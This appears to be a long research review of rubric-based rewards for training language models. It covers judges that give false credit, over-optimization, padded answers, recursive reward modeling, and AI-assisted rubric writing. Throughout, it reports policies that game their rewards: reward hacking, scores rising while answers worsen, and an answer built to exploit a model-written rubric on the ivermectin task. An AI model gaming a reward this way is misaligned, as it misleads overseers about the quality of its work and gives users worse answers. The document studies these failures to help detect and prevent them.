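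*RuACT* handles the problem during training by splitting a saturated criterion into finer ones. Suppose every answer in a group urges emergency care, which is worth 5 points. A language model might propose two narrower criteria: telling the patient to call an ambulance instead of driving, and explaining why the pain could be dangerous. Half of the 5 points stay with the original criterion and the new ones share the rest, so emergency care keeps the same weight in the rubric. The answers no longer tie, because one that meets neither new criterion gets 2.5 points, one that meets one of them gets 3.75, and one that meets both gets all 5.

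The model that proposes these criteria sees only the prompt and the original criterion, and the system keeps a proposal only if the current answers get different marks on it. Of about 93,500 proposals, the system kept 21%, while 64% gave all eight answers in the group the same mark.

It is easy to create differences, and harder to create differences that track quality. *RuACT* checked this with a separate model that judged the answers without seeing the criteria's verdicts:

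| Criteria used for the reward | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with the separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| Original plus finer criteria | 88.9% | 60.8% |
| Original plus mismatched finer criteria | 90.4% | 53.6% |

A tie in the reward counts as half an agreement. Excluding ties, accuracy is roughly 62% with both the original criteria and the finer ones. The finer criteria seem to have separated many more answers, which is useful, but with about the same modest accuracy. The mismatched criteria separated the most pairs but were right only about 54% of the time.

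The proposals came from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model much larger than the policy, and no expert checked them. Adding the finer criteria to ordinary training raised the larger policy's average score over the four benchmarks from 56.5% to 57.3%, about as much as changing the weights did.

People can also supply the distinctions. The rubric writers who work with Mehta and colleagues read several model answers to a prompt before they write any criteria, mainly to work out what the user wants. An expert who does this can notice and reward a merit she wouldn't have thought of herself. But she has to do it again as the policy improves, which takes more of the time that rubrics are supposed to save. Even that may not be enough, as Ye and Benton found when they rewrote their rubrics for stories.

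### A rubric that has run out, or an author who has

A rubric can't rank two answers that both get full marks, but the expert who wrote it may be able to. The simplest way to find out is to show her both answers, without telling her which came from later in training, and ask which is better and why.

If the expert can explain the difference between the answers, as the lawyer could with the unregistered deposit, she can still rank answers that her rubric can't, and she can write the missing criterion. If she consistently prefers one answer but can't say why, more criteria won't help, though her comparisons still could. If she has no steady preference, the answers may be equally good, or the difference may be beyond her. Even a steady preference can be wrong, since she may share a mistake with her whole profession, as the physicians do about drug A.

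*RuACT* provides some indirect evidence about how often a saturated criterion hides a real difference between answers. Its separate judge gave the answers unequal quality scores for 71% of the saturated criteria it examined. This suggests rubrics often stop distinguishing between answers well before judges do. But any variation in the scores counted, however small, so part of the 71% may be noise.

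Human experts are less certain about close calls. In *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's choice between two quality levels matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, although they were usually looking at different versions of the documents. Goel and colleagues' experts also often disagreed about research plans. When experts disagree this much, it would take many judgements to establish that they can still tell two excellent answers apart, and more to turn the difference into a criterion.

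Those who see rubrics as scalable oversight need to show that rubric authors who know less than the policy can keep finding differences between top answers. Zhang et al. and *RuACT* tested the easier case, in which a stronger model finds these differences for a weaker one.

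## Whether a higher rubric score still means a better answer

Training on a rubric stops helping once the rubric can no longer rank the best answers. If the answers get worse while the score keeps rising, training does harm and the rising score hides the harm. Researchers call this stage over-optimization. The rubric score is only a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. A policy is reward hacking when it learns to raise the score in ways that don't improve the answer.

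Even if rubrics can only bring a model up to expert level, a higher score has to mean a better answer during that training. Several studies from 2026 found that it often doesn't.

### Credit for things the answer doesn't do

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI distinguish two reasons a rubric score can rise without the answer getting better. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or it may mark every criterion correctly but the rubric doesn't cover what is wrong with the answer.

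To measure the judge's errors, they trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts and on science prompts, each time with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and again with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

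| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent gains late in training were false credits. The share of false credits rose during training, which could mean more false credits or fewer real ones. For example, if false credits stay at 39 while real ones fall from 61 to 21, the false share rises from 39% to 65%. But Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of false credits also grew as training went on.

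The medical policy trained with the weak judge kept most of its real improvement. The panel's score for it rose from 24.6% to 37.9% of the available points, then slipped to 36.0%. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge ended at 31.6%.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a compound criterion, such as "urges emergency care and explains why", when it merely implied what the criterion required, or when it made a related claim instead of the exact one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same.

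The panel also makes mistakes. Across about 3,200 human expert verdicts per domain, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the credit that the panel rejected under the strong judge may therefore have been deserved.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested more directly whether judges respond to what an answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had marked as meeting a criterion, and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required but keep the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. In one example, the rubric requires the model to ask where a heart patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

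This problem also occurs with rubrics written by physicians. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench rubrics, its reward rose while its scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

A stronger judge's scores can fall steeply as training continues. *Rubric Dropout* describes policies trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked every 20 steps by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much to run. When Qwen3-8B trained on science rubrics, Sonnet's score on a separate test peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell to about 46% by step 600. In medicine, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. A constant bias in either judge couldn't make their scores move in opposite directions, but errors that change as the policy changes could.

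*Rubric Dropout* tested leaving out random criteria at each training step, which slowed the fall. With half the criteria dropped, the science policy lost 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. But dropout hardly changed the best score during training. Stopping the ordinary medical run at its peak would have given 31.2%, while the best late average with dropout was 30.1%. Dropout therefore mainly helps a laboratory that can't tell when its answers are getting worse, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

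### A correct judge and a worse answer

Better marking doesn't solve the second problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. They chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4% when they weren't.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the rubric-free judges rated the trained answers higher for completeness (5.63, up from 4.56) but lower for factual correctness (4.00, down from 4.85), conciseness (2.80, down from 5.71) and overall quality (3.89, down from 4.91). The answers had become nearly three times as long.

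Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including specific content. Such criteria made up 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to criteria about errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can list ten facts that an answer should include much more easily than all the ways it might mislead someone.

Longer answers can also contain more mistakes even if the share of claims that are wrong stays the same. If 5% of a model's claims are wrong, an answer with 10 claims contains half an error on average, and one with 30 claims contains one and a half. Consistent with this, the number of incorrect claims tended to rise as the rubric score for a given prompt rose during training, but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed with the score. This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether adding criteria about errors would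 prevent the increase.

The rubric-free judges may also have been stricter than most readers, because their instructions told them to watch for padding and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they count against a policy that has learned to include everything.

The conflict was milder on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight goes to avoiding errors and unwanted content. The same policy's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points, and the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model in 57% of non-tied comparisons. This suggests that HealthBench's rubrics measure quality better, but it isn't evidence that they would make a safer reward, because the policy wasn't trained on them.

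### How easy criteria pay for a missed decision

A rubric can include the most important criterion and still reward an answer that fails it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of this problem to how most methods add up criteria. Two of the chest-pain answers tied at 9/14 for this reason.

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. A rubric gives 10 points for stating clearly when the baby needs emergency care, and 2 points for each of ten smaller items. Four of these are about when to worry, such as asking the baby's age, and six are about comfort, such as offering fluids. A short answer that gives the emergency advice and covers the four items about when to worry scores 18/30. A long answer that covers all ten smaller items but leaves out the emergency advice scores 20/30, so training favours it.

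*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose the emergency advice and the four related points form a group worth 18, and the six comfort points form another worth 12. The short answer still scores 18/30, but the long one drops to 12/30.

The grouping changes what the policy gains by improving. Let pᵢ be the probability that an answer meets criterion i, wᵢ the criterion's weight, W the total weight and W_k the weight of the group that contains it. If the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, a small rise in pᵢ increases the average reward at this rate:

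criteria added up: wᵢ / W

criteria grouped: (W_k / W) × the product of the other probabilities in the group

When criterion scores are added, meeting an easy criterion earns its full weight whatever else the answer gets wrong. When criteria are grouped, it earns little unless the answer is also likely to meet the others. If the policy gives the emergency advice in 30% of answers and asks the baby's age in 90%, a small rise in the first figure increases the grouped reward three times as much as an equal rise in the second, whatever weights the author gave the two criteria.

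ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group. If an answer does what the clause describes, such as delaying urgent care, the whole group fails. A language model writes the groups and clauses before training begins.

To see whether adding really causes harm, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on automatically written medical rubrics and measured two things on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria that physicians wrote for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician criteria about whether the answer makes the right decision for this person, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept the second set out of training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked both:

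| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Added up, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Added up, with critical criteria weighted more heavily | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

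Ordinary rubric training raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. On the real prompt "My baby has a fever", the policy trained this way wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physician criteria that applied. The ProRubric policy wrote about half as much and met both.

Coverage is the usual kind of HealthBench score, and it rose despite the loss, so the HealthBench gains in Gunjal and colleagues' earlier experiments could hide a similar one. Their gain on GPQA-Diamond couldn't, because that benchmark has an answer key.

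Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. But a single overall rating and a version that gave partial credit within groups both did as well as ProRubric. The benefit seems to come from considering criteria together, and all-or-nothing marking doesn't appear essential.

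After training with ProRubric, appropriateness was still 17 points below where it started, and answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's. ProRubric adds up its group scores too, so a policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying others.

The size of the loss is uncertain. Scores fell by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna, and only 8 with a judge from the same family as the training judge. Scores fell under all three judges, though, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts matched physicians' verdicts nearly as well as physicians' verdicts matched one another.

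The loss also came early in training. When the researchers repeated the training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. Stopping at the peak would have worked for the policies in *Rubric Dropout*, but here it would have meant hardly training at all. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model kept appropriateness at 49.3, but with that penalty coverage rose by less than 2 points.

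Using rubrics only to choose examples for fine-tuning had a better result. The researchers fine-tuned the untrained model to imitate published answers, each the highest-scoring of six on a rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench score improved by about as much as with ProRubric. However, the source of the answers changed along with the training method, and the imitating model got worse at multiple-choice questions in medicine and science. Still, the result fits the idea that a rubric can be good enough to choose among six finished answers but not to remain reliable as a reward over hundreds of training steps.

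### Where judges preferred the trained policy

Outside medicine, rubric training did much better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the experiment in three other domains and had two AI judges compare answers without seeing a rubric or knowing which model had written them. The percentages below leave out ties and cases where the verdict depended on the order of the answers. The appropriateness scores come from four general criteria, such as putting the main request first and avoiding repetition:

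| Domain | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 34% | 6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 99% | 10% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 76% | 55% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 100% | 99% |

Writing improved, so adding up criteria doesn't always make answers worse. The researchers don't know why writing was different, but they suggest the policy may have worked the extra material into the text instead of tacking it on.

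The judges disagreed almost completely about the science answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overwhelmingly preferred the trained policy's answers, even though it passed at most 1% of them on avoiding repetition, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's. It apparently gave more weight to completeness than to brevity, and GPT-5.6-luna didn't. Two human readers could disagree in the same way if one wanted a reference work and the other a quick explanation.

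Human experts in Goel and colleagues' study also preferred the research plans written by the rubric-trained model. The reward in that study included a word limit and general guidelines, which may have prevented some of the padding seen in medical answers.

### When the judge prefers the machine to the expert

The near-unanimous verdict on writing depends on AI judges having good taste. Recent research at Meta, described in Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), gives some reason to doubt that they do. The researchers removed sections from published computer-science papers, had a model write replacements of about the same length, and asked AI judges to choose between the two. The judges preferred the AI's section 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which models wrote and judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the AI's section scored higher every time.

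The rubrics tended to penalise experts for deliberately leaving things out. A good introduction doesn't try to summarise the whole paper, but a checklist of the paper's contributions gives more points to one that does. Training on such a rubric would push a model towards the kind of writing the researchers wanted to avoid.

The researchers revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' passages scored higher than the model's. In a first check on five papers held back for validation, the AI's sections initially scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the experts'. After seven rounds of revision, the experts' sections led by 2.76 points. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B using the new rubrics. In blind comparisons, they preferred the trained model's sections for their own papers to the untrained model's 16 times out of 18, and readers preferred its stories 19 times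 out of 20. Its Wikipedia articles improved only from 2.7 to 4.0 on a scale where human writing scores 10.

According to Novaknown, nobody outside Meta has tested the method. The human comparisons were also between two versions of the model, so they don't confirm the method's assumption that the experts' sections were better than the AI's to begin with. That assumption is sensible while experts do write better, but if the model overtook them, revising the rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher would teach it to write worse.

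### Noticing a decline without a better judge

Researchers noticed these problems because they could check the training reward against a better measure. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of stronger models, as did Fan and Yoon. *Rubric Dropout* used a more expensive judge, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used physician criteria kept out of training, and Meta's researchers used text written by experts. The researchers don't say so, but their studies together suggest that a laboratory with only the training reward would have seen the score rise and concluded that the answers were improving. A laboratory whose model was already better than every available expert and every other model might have no better measure to use.

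These results don't prove that rubrics stop working at expert level. The trained models had between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and their answers were mostly well below what an expert would write. The problems therefore appeared long before the models could have surpassed the experts who wrote the rubrics. But within this range, larger models still had the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new credit that was false rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had for the smaller model.

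An expert who read the answers would also have noticed most of the damage. It takes no medical training to see that 11,000 characters is too much for a frightened parent. The rubric writer could then add the missing criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested one that requires the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Including it in every rubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 when scores were added in the ordinary way, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The rubric writers could still recognise a bad answer, but had trouble saying beforehand what makes an answer good. Experts who read answers regularly would catch many such failures, though this would use up some of the time that rubrics save.

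Above expert level, the worrying failures are those that experts can't see by reading. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no other judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, have it write ten answers, and calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it)

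Both log-probabilities are averages per token. If they are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.4. A gap close to zero means the policy already answers much as it would if it could read the rubric. During training with the weak judge, the gap moved towards zero and then stalled or reversed at about the time the panel's score peaked. Across three model sizes, stopping training when the gap was closest to zero would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its best, compared with up to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak.

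This signal could be very useful when the judge is unreliable, because it replaces the judge's verdicts with the policy's own understanding of the criteria. But it depends on the criteria being right. If a rubric recommends the wrong drug, the policy will recommend it too when it sees the rubric, and the gap will close as training teaches it to do so without the rubric. The signal also misses any fault that the rubric doesn't mention. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model.

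Another option is to damage answers deliberately and measure how the reward changes, which can warn of trouble even before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made small changes to the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the ordinary rubric reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing.

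Such tests don't require full expertise, since making an answer worse is easier than judging how good it is. But someone must still know which parts of the answer matter, because an author who doesn't understand why a sentence is there can't tell whether deleting it should lower the score.

Sandwiching could test how well these signals work if the less expert rubric writers also had to decide when to stop training, using the gap, damaged answers and their own reading. Suppose the better experts later scored the model at 60 before training and 70 at its best. Stopping at 66 would have kept 6 of the 10 possible points of improvement, but if the writers had stopped at 55, they would have made the model worse while believing they had improved it.

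## Recursive reward modeling and rubrics written with AI help

When experts can no longer judge a model's answers unaided, other models might help them. Leike, Krueger and colleagues turned this idea into a research programme at DeepMind in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In their scheme, recursive reward modeling, people train a model on work they can judge alone, then use it to help them judge harder work. Those judgements train a second model, which helps them judge still harder work, and so on.

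Ordinary reward modeling trains a policy on a model of people's judgements, so it fails when people can't tell good results from bad ones. For example, Leike and colleagues note that machine code is too technical for most people to judge, and that the effects of a new gene in an ecosystem may appear only much later.

### One task over two rounds

Suppose the lawyer who missed the new three-year limit wants to train a model to write 60-page court briefs. Each brief cites about 200 laws and earlier cases, far more than she can look up for every draft.

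In the first round, she trains a helper on the smaller job of checking a single citation. The helper reports whether the brief's account of the law is still accurate and quotes the current text. She can check each report in a few minutes, so she can give feedback on enough of them to train the helper.

In the second round, the new model writes two briefs for the same case, and the helper checks all 400 citations. In one brief, the helper flags the two-year limit and quotes last spring's amendment. The lawyer reads the amendment, realises that her own knowledge was out of date too, and chooses the other brief. Many such choices train a reward model for brief writing. In a third round, the trained brief writer could help her judge something harder, such as a proposed reform of the housing code.

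The lawyer learned about the amendment while judging, so her choice rewarded knowledge she didn't have when she started. A rubric she wrote alone beforehand would have rewarded answers that used the old limit.

### What recursive reward modeling assumes

Like the optimistic case for rubrics, recursive reward modeling assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer can be as hard as finding it. They expect judging to be easier again if the model must also explain its answer, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to come up with. The scheme also requires each helper's job to be simpler and narrower than the work it helps to judge.

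Mistakes must not build up from round to round either, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether they would. Suppose the lawyer's own slips spoil 5% of her judgements, and the mistakes of the previous round's helper spoil some more:

error rate in this round = 5% + c × (error rate in the previous round)

If c is 0.5, the error rate rises from 5% to 7.5% to 8.75% and never passes 10%. If c is 1.2, it reaches 37% by the fifth round. Leike and colleagues suggest using several helpers at once, or training helpers to look for and counteract mistakes, which would lower c.

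The person in charge also has to divide the judging into parts that cover everything important. If she leaves out an aspect, the next model may behave in any way on it. A lawyer whose only helper checks citations could reward briefs with perfect citations and terrible arguments. Rubric authors have the same problem when they forget a criterion. Leike and colleagues propose that one model suggest how to divide the judging and another point out what the division omits. If the parts are criteria, this is a way of writing rubrics with AI help.

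They also draw an analogy with logic. Ordinary reward modeling resembles asking whether there is an answer x that a person would approve, or ∃x φ(x). With one round of help, the question becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), which one can read as asking for an answer x that holds up whatever objection y the helper raises. A fixed rubric tests only the objections its author listed:

∃x [φ(x, y₁) ∧ φ(x, y₂) ∧ … ∧ φ(x, yₙ)]

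A helper that reads the finished answer may find an objection that isn't on the list.

### Early tests with human judges

OpenAI tested parts of the idea in three studies between 2021 and 2024, with models much weaker than today's.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize novels. The model summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. At each level, people compared summaries by reading only the passages or lower-level summaries they were based on, so they never had to read the novel. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per judgement.

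To test the result, pairs of people read 40 popular new books in full and rated the summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as did some human-written ones, but on average the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones.

Mistakes did build up. Summaries of whole books scored well below summaries at any single step, and training on all the levels worked no better than training on the lowest two levels at the start of each book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model wrote that he wanted her hand in marriage. Someone judging the next level up would see only the proposal and might well reward a summary for including it.

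In the second study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in short summaries. In one example, the summary of a story about a king fails to mention that he is a character in the video game Minecraft. People given such critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the planted flaw 50% more often when someone had written a summary to mislead.

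The same models could often detect that a summary was flawed without being able to describe the flaw. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap closed as models got larger. A helper model that proposes criteria may therefore leave out criteria for some flaws it can detect. Human experts have a similar gap between recognising a good answer and saying what makes it good.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested AI critics on realistic programming tasks in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. The researchers then trained a new critic, CriticGPT, using people's ratings of its comments. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, even though the reviewers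 had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who started from its comments often deleted some, so reviewers and CriticGPT together reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone, while catching about as many real ones. But the reviewers seldom added comments of their own. Rubric writers who start from a model's draft may likewise seldom add criteria that are missing from it.

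### How much recursion a rubric contains

When an expert writes a fixed rubric alone, there is no recursion, because no model helps her decide what makes an answer good. The judge only applies her criteria to many answers. If a model proposes criteria or criticises her draft, and she decides what to keep, she carries out one step of recursive reward modeling. To continue the recursion, she would train a policy on that rubric and then use the policy to help her write rubrics for harder tasks.

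The timing still differs, because Leike and colleagues' judge gets help while looking at a finished result, whereas a rubric's author usually finishes the rubric before the policy writes anything. A model can add criteria during training based on what the policy writes, but an expert would have to keep coming back to approve them.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, avoid this by moving the expert up a level. In their system, built at Alibaba, people don't write criteria for each prompt. They help write a guideline that tells a model how to write criteria. The model looks at two answers, notes how they differ, and produces weighted criteria for that pair alone. For each criterion it gives a verdict v from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to +2 (much better), and the overall score is:

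s = Σ w·v / Σ w

To avoid comparing every pair, the system picks one answer at random from the group and compares each of the others with it, so a group of 16 needs only 15 comparisons. When the system makes mistakes in a field, experts can study them and revise the guideline without retraining the judge.

Leike and colleagues expected human feedback to become more abstract in this way as the recursion went on. More abstract feedback saves experts a great deal of time, but they never see most of the criteria that result from their guideline. A mistaken criterion gets corrected only if someone notices its effects.

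### Adding criteria while the policy trains

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (October 2025), from Scale AI, tests whether adding criteria during training improves on a rubric that people wrote beforehand. At each step, the current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a comparison model, either the policy before training or the policy from the previous step, writes eight more. OpenAI's o3-mini then lists the differences between each pair of answers that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. It merges the duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria to add to the human-written ones for that prompt.

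The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday prompts and, separately, on expert prompts in science and maths. The table gives the results when the comparison model was the policy from the previous step. The rubric scores use only human-written criteria, on prompts kept out of training. AlpacaEval is a test in which a model compares answers with those of a fixed rival:

| Reward used in training | Everyday rubric score | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Expert rubric score | GPQA-Diamond |
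|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Human rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Human rubrics, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| Human rubrics, plus criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

The new criteria improved every measure, and they worked better when o3-mini compared two answers than when it looked at one. Ye and Benton, by contrast, got little from rewriting their shared rubrics after the first round. But the new criteria's most impressive gain, 8.6 points in AlpacaEval wins, shrinks to 2.4 after adjusting for length, and their gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about four of its 198 questions. The human rubrics alone had raised AlpacaEval wins by 16.4 points, but the length adjustment removes that gain completely.

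No expert approved o3-mini's criteria. It was instructed not to use its own knowledge and to base every criterion on something in one of the answers. This stops it from inventing requirements, but it can also turn an answer's mistake into a requirement. The false claim about limewater, which the paper counts as a merit, could have become a criterion in this way. A chemist would have quickly removed it, but someone who knew less chemistry might have thought it was a good criterion.

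### Rubrics that reward a dishonest answer

A criterion can look reasonable and still reward the wrong thing. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens when models write rubrics by themselves. Each of its 169 tasks pushes toward a conclusion that the supplied documents don't support, so an honest answer has to explain what is missing.

One task requires a single percentage for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, including infection. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients. A rubric written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trial exists. An answer written to exploit the rubric claimed this and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

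Qin and colleagues count a rubric as exploited if such an answer scores at least as high as an honest one and also breaks a "certificate", a record of what the evidence allows an answer to claim. On 150 tasks, each of eleven models had between 8% and 26% of its rubrics exploited. The range was 36% to 98% on 45 tasks chosen because at least two of three reference models had already failed on them. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. On those 45 tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

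Rubrics that followed the certificates were never exploited on the same 45 tasks. The model that looked for violations used the same certificates, so this result is weaker than it sounds. It does show that a sound rubric is possible for these tasks if its author understands why the question has no answer.

The exact rates are uncertain. Changing only the model that looked for violations, while keeping one model's rubrics and the attacking answers fixed, raised the rate from 33% to 76% with one replacement and to 67% with another. The attacker could also read the rubric, whereas a policy in training has to discover the rubric's weaknesses by trial and error.

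Still, a reviewer who could tell which rubrics were safer could have prevented many of the failures. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, and for 27 of the 45 tasks, some of the six were exploited and others weren't. The model could therefore write a safer rubric for those tasks, but it didn't do so reliably.

### Teaching a judge to distrust rubrics

The judge itself might do this picking. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) first measured how much a bad rubric hurts a judge that has to choose the better of two answers. They took 300 difficult pairs for which a small model had written at least one good rubric and one bad one, according to GPT-5:

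| Rubric given to the judge | Accuracy of Tulu3-8B | Accuracy of Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| One picked at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| A good one | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| A bad one | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on whether they separated the better answer from the worse one, so good rubrics were bound to help somewhat. It is more worrying that bad rubrics made judges less accurate than they were with no rubric, because it means judges followed bad criteria even where they would have chosen correctly by themselves.

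To prevent this, Kawabata and Sugawara had the small model write 16 rubrics for each of about 5,000 pairs, and measured how far each rubric moved the judge towards the correct choice or away from it. They kept the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair. One copy of the model learned to write rubrics like the helpful ones. Another learned to label rubrics as helpful or misleading, and to judge without the ones it labeled misleading.

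When nine in ten rubrics were bad, the retrained Qwen3 judge was right about 70% of the time, compared with 52% for a judge not trained to reject rubrics. The weaker Tulu3 judge improved too, from 39% to 46%. But when nine in ten rubrics were good, it did slightly worse than the judge that followed every rubric, apparently because it rejected some useful ones.

The training depended on knowing which answer in each pair was better. People can supply that label as long as they can still compare the answers, and it is much easier to collect than a rubric. But if experts consistently chose the wrong answer, the judge would learn to rely on rubrics that share their mistake and reject rubrics that correct it.

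### Can the author spot a bad criterion?

AI help clearly makes the author's job easier in one respect, because she only has to recognise a good criterion when a model proposes it, rather than think of every one in advance. The lawyer who forgot about registering the deposit would accept "checks whether the landlord registered the deposit" at once. The panels that preferred other people's or models' answers suggest that people can recognise more than they can come up with. If so, this help could take a rubric well beyond what its author would have written alone.

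When an expert writes a rubric with AI help, its quality is limited by her ability to tell sound proposals from plausible bad ones. Suppose a model proposes ten criteria, of which eight are sound and two are wrong. If she accepts 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the wrong ones, she keeps on average 7.2 sound criteria and 0.6 wrong ones, so about 8% of her rubric is wrong. If she accepts 90% of both, 20% of it is wrong, the same share as in the model's proposals, so those proposals determine what the rubric rewards and her review doesn't improve it.

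Whether the author can do better than that depends largely on the reasons the model can give her. The physician who believes in drug A would reject the criterion "recommends drug B". If the model also showed her a large trial in which patients on drug B lived longer, she could read the trial and change her mind. The rubric would then reward something that neither she nor her colleagues had known, so the model's help would do more than save them time. But a model could also support a bad criterion with an impressive trial that has a hidden flaw, which she would have to find.

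Researchers could measure this ability by adapting McAleese and colleagues' method of planting bugs. They would choose tasks on which leading specialists know much more than ordinary practitioners. The specialists would write both sound criteria and plausible but wrong ones, explain what is wrong with each wrong one, and keep only the wrong ones that an AI critic sometimes misses. Practitioners would then review a mix of the two, some working alone, some with a model's argument in favor of each criterion, and some with arguments for and against. The measure would be the difference between the share of sound criteria they accept and the share of wrong ones.

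Planted criteria may differ from the mistakes models make naturally, so the mixture should also include real model proposals, which the specialists would mark separately. Repeating the test with stronger models would show whether better arguments help practitioners judge more accurately or only make them agree more often.

The second half of the experiment would train the same policy on four kinds of rubric and have the specialists, who had no part in training, score the answers blind. Invented scores show how to read the outcome:

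| Who wrote the rubric | Specialists' score for the trained policy |
|---|---|
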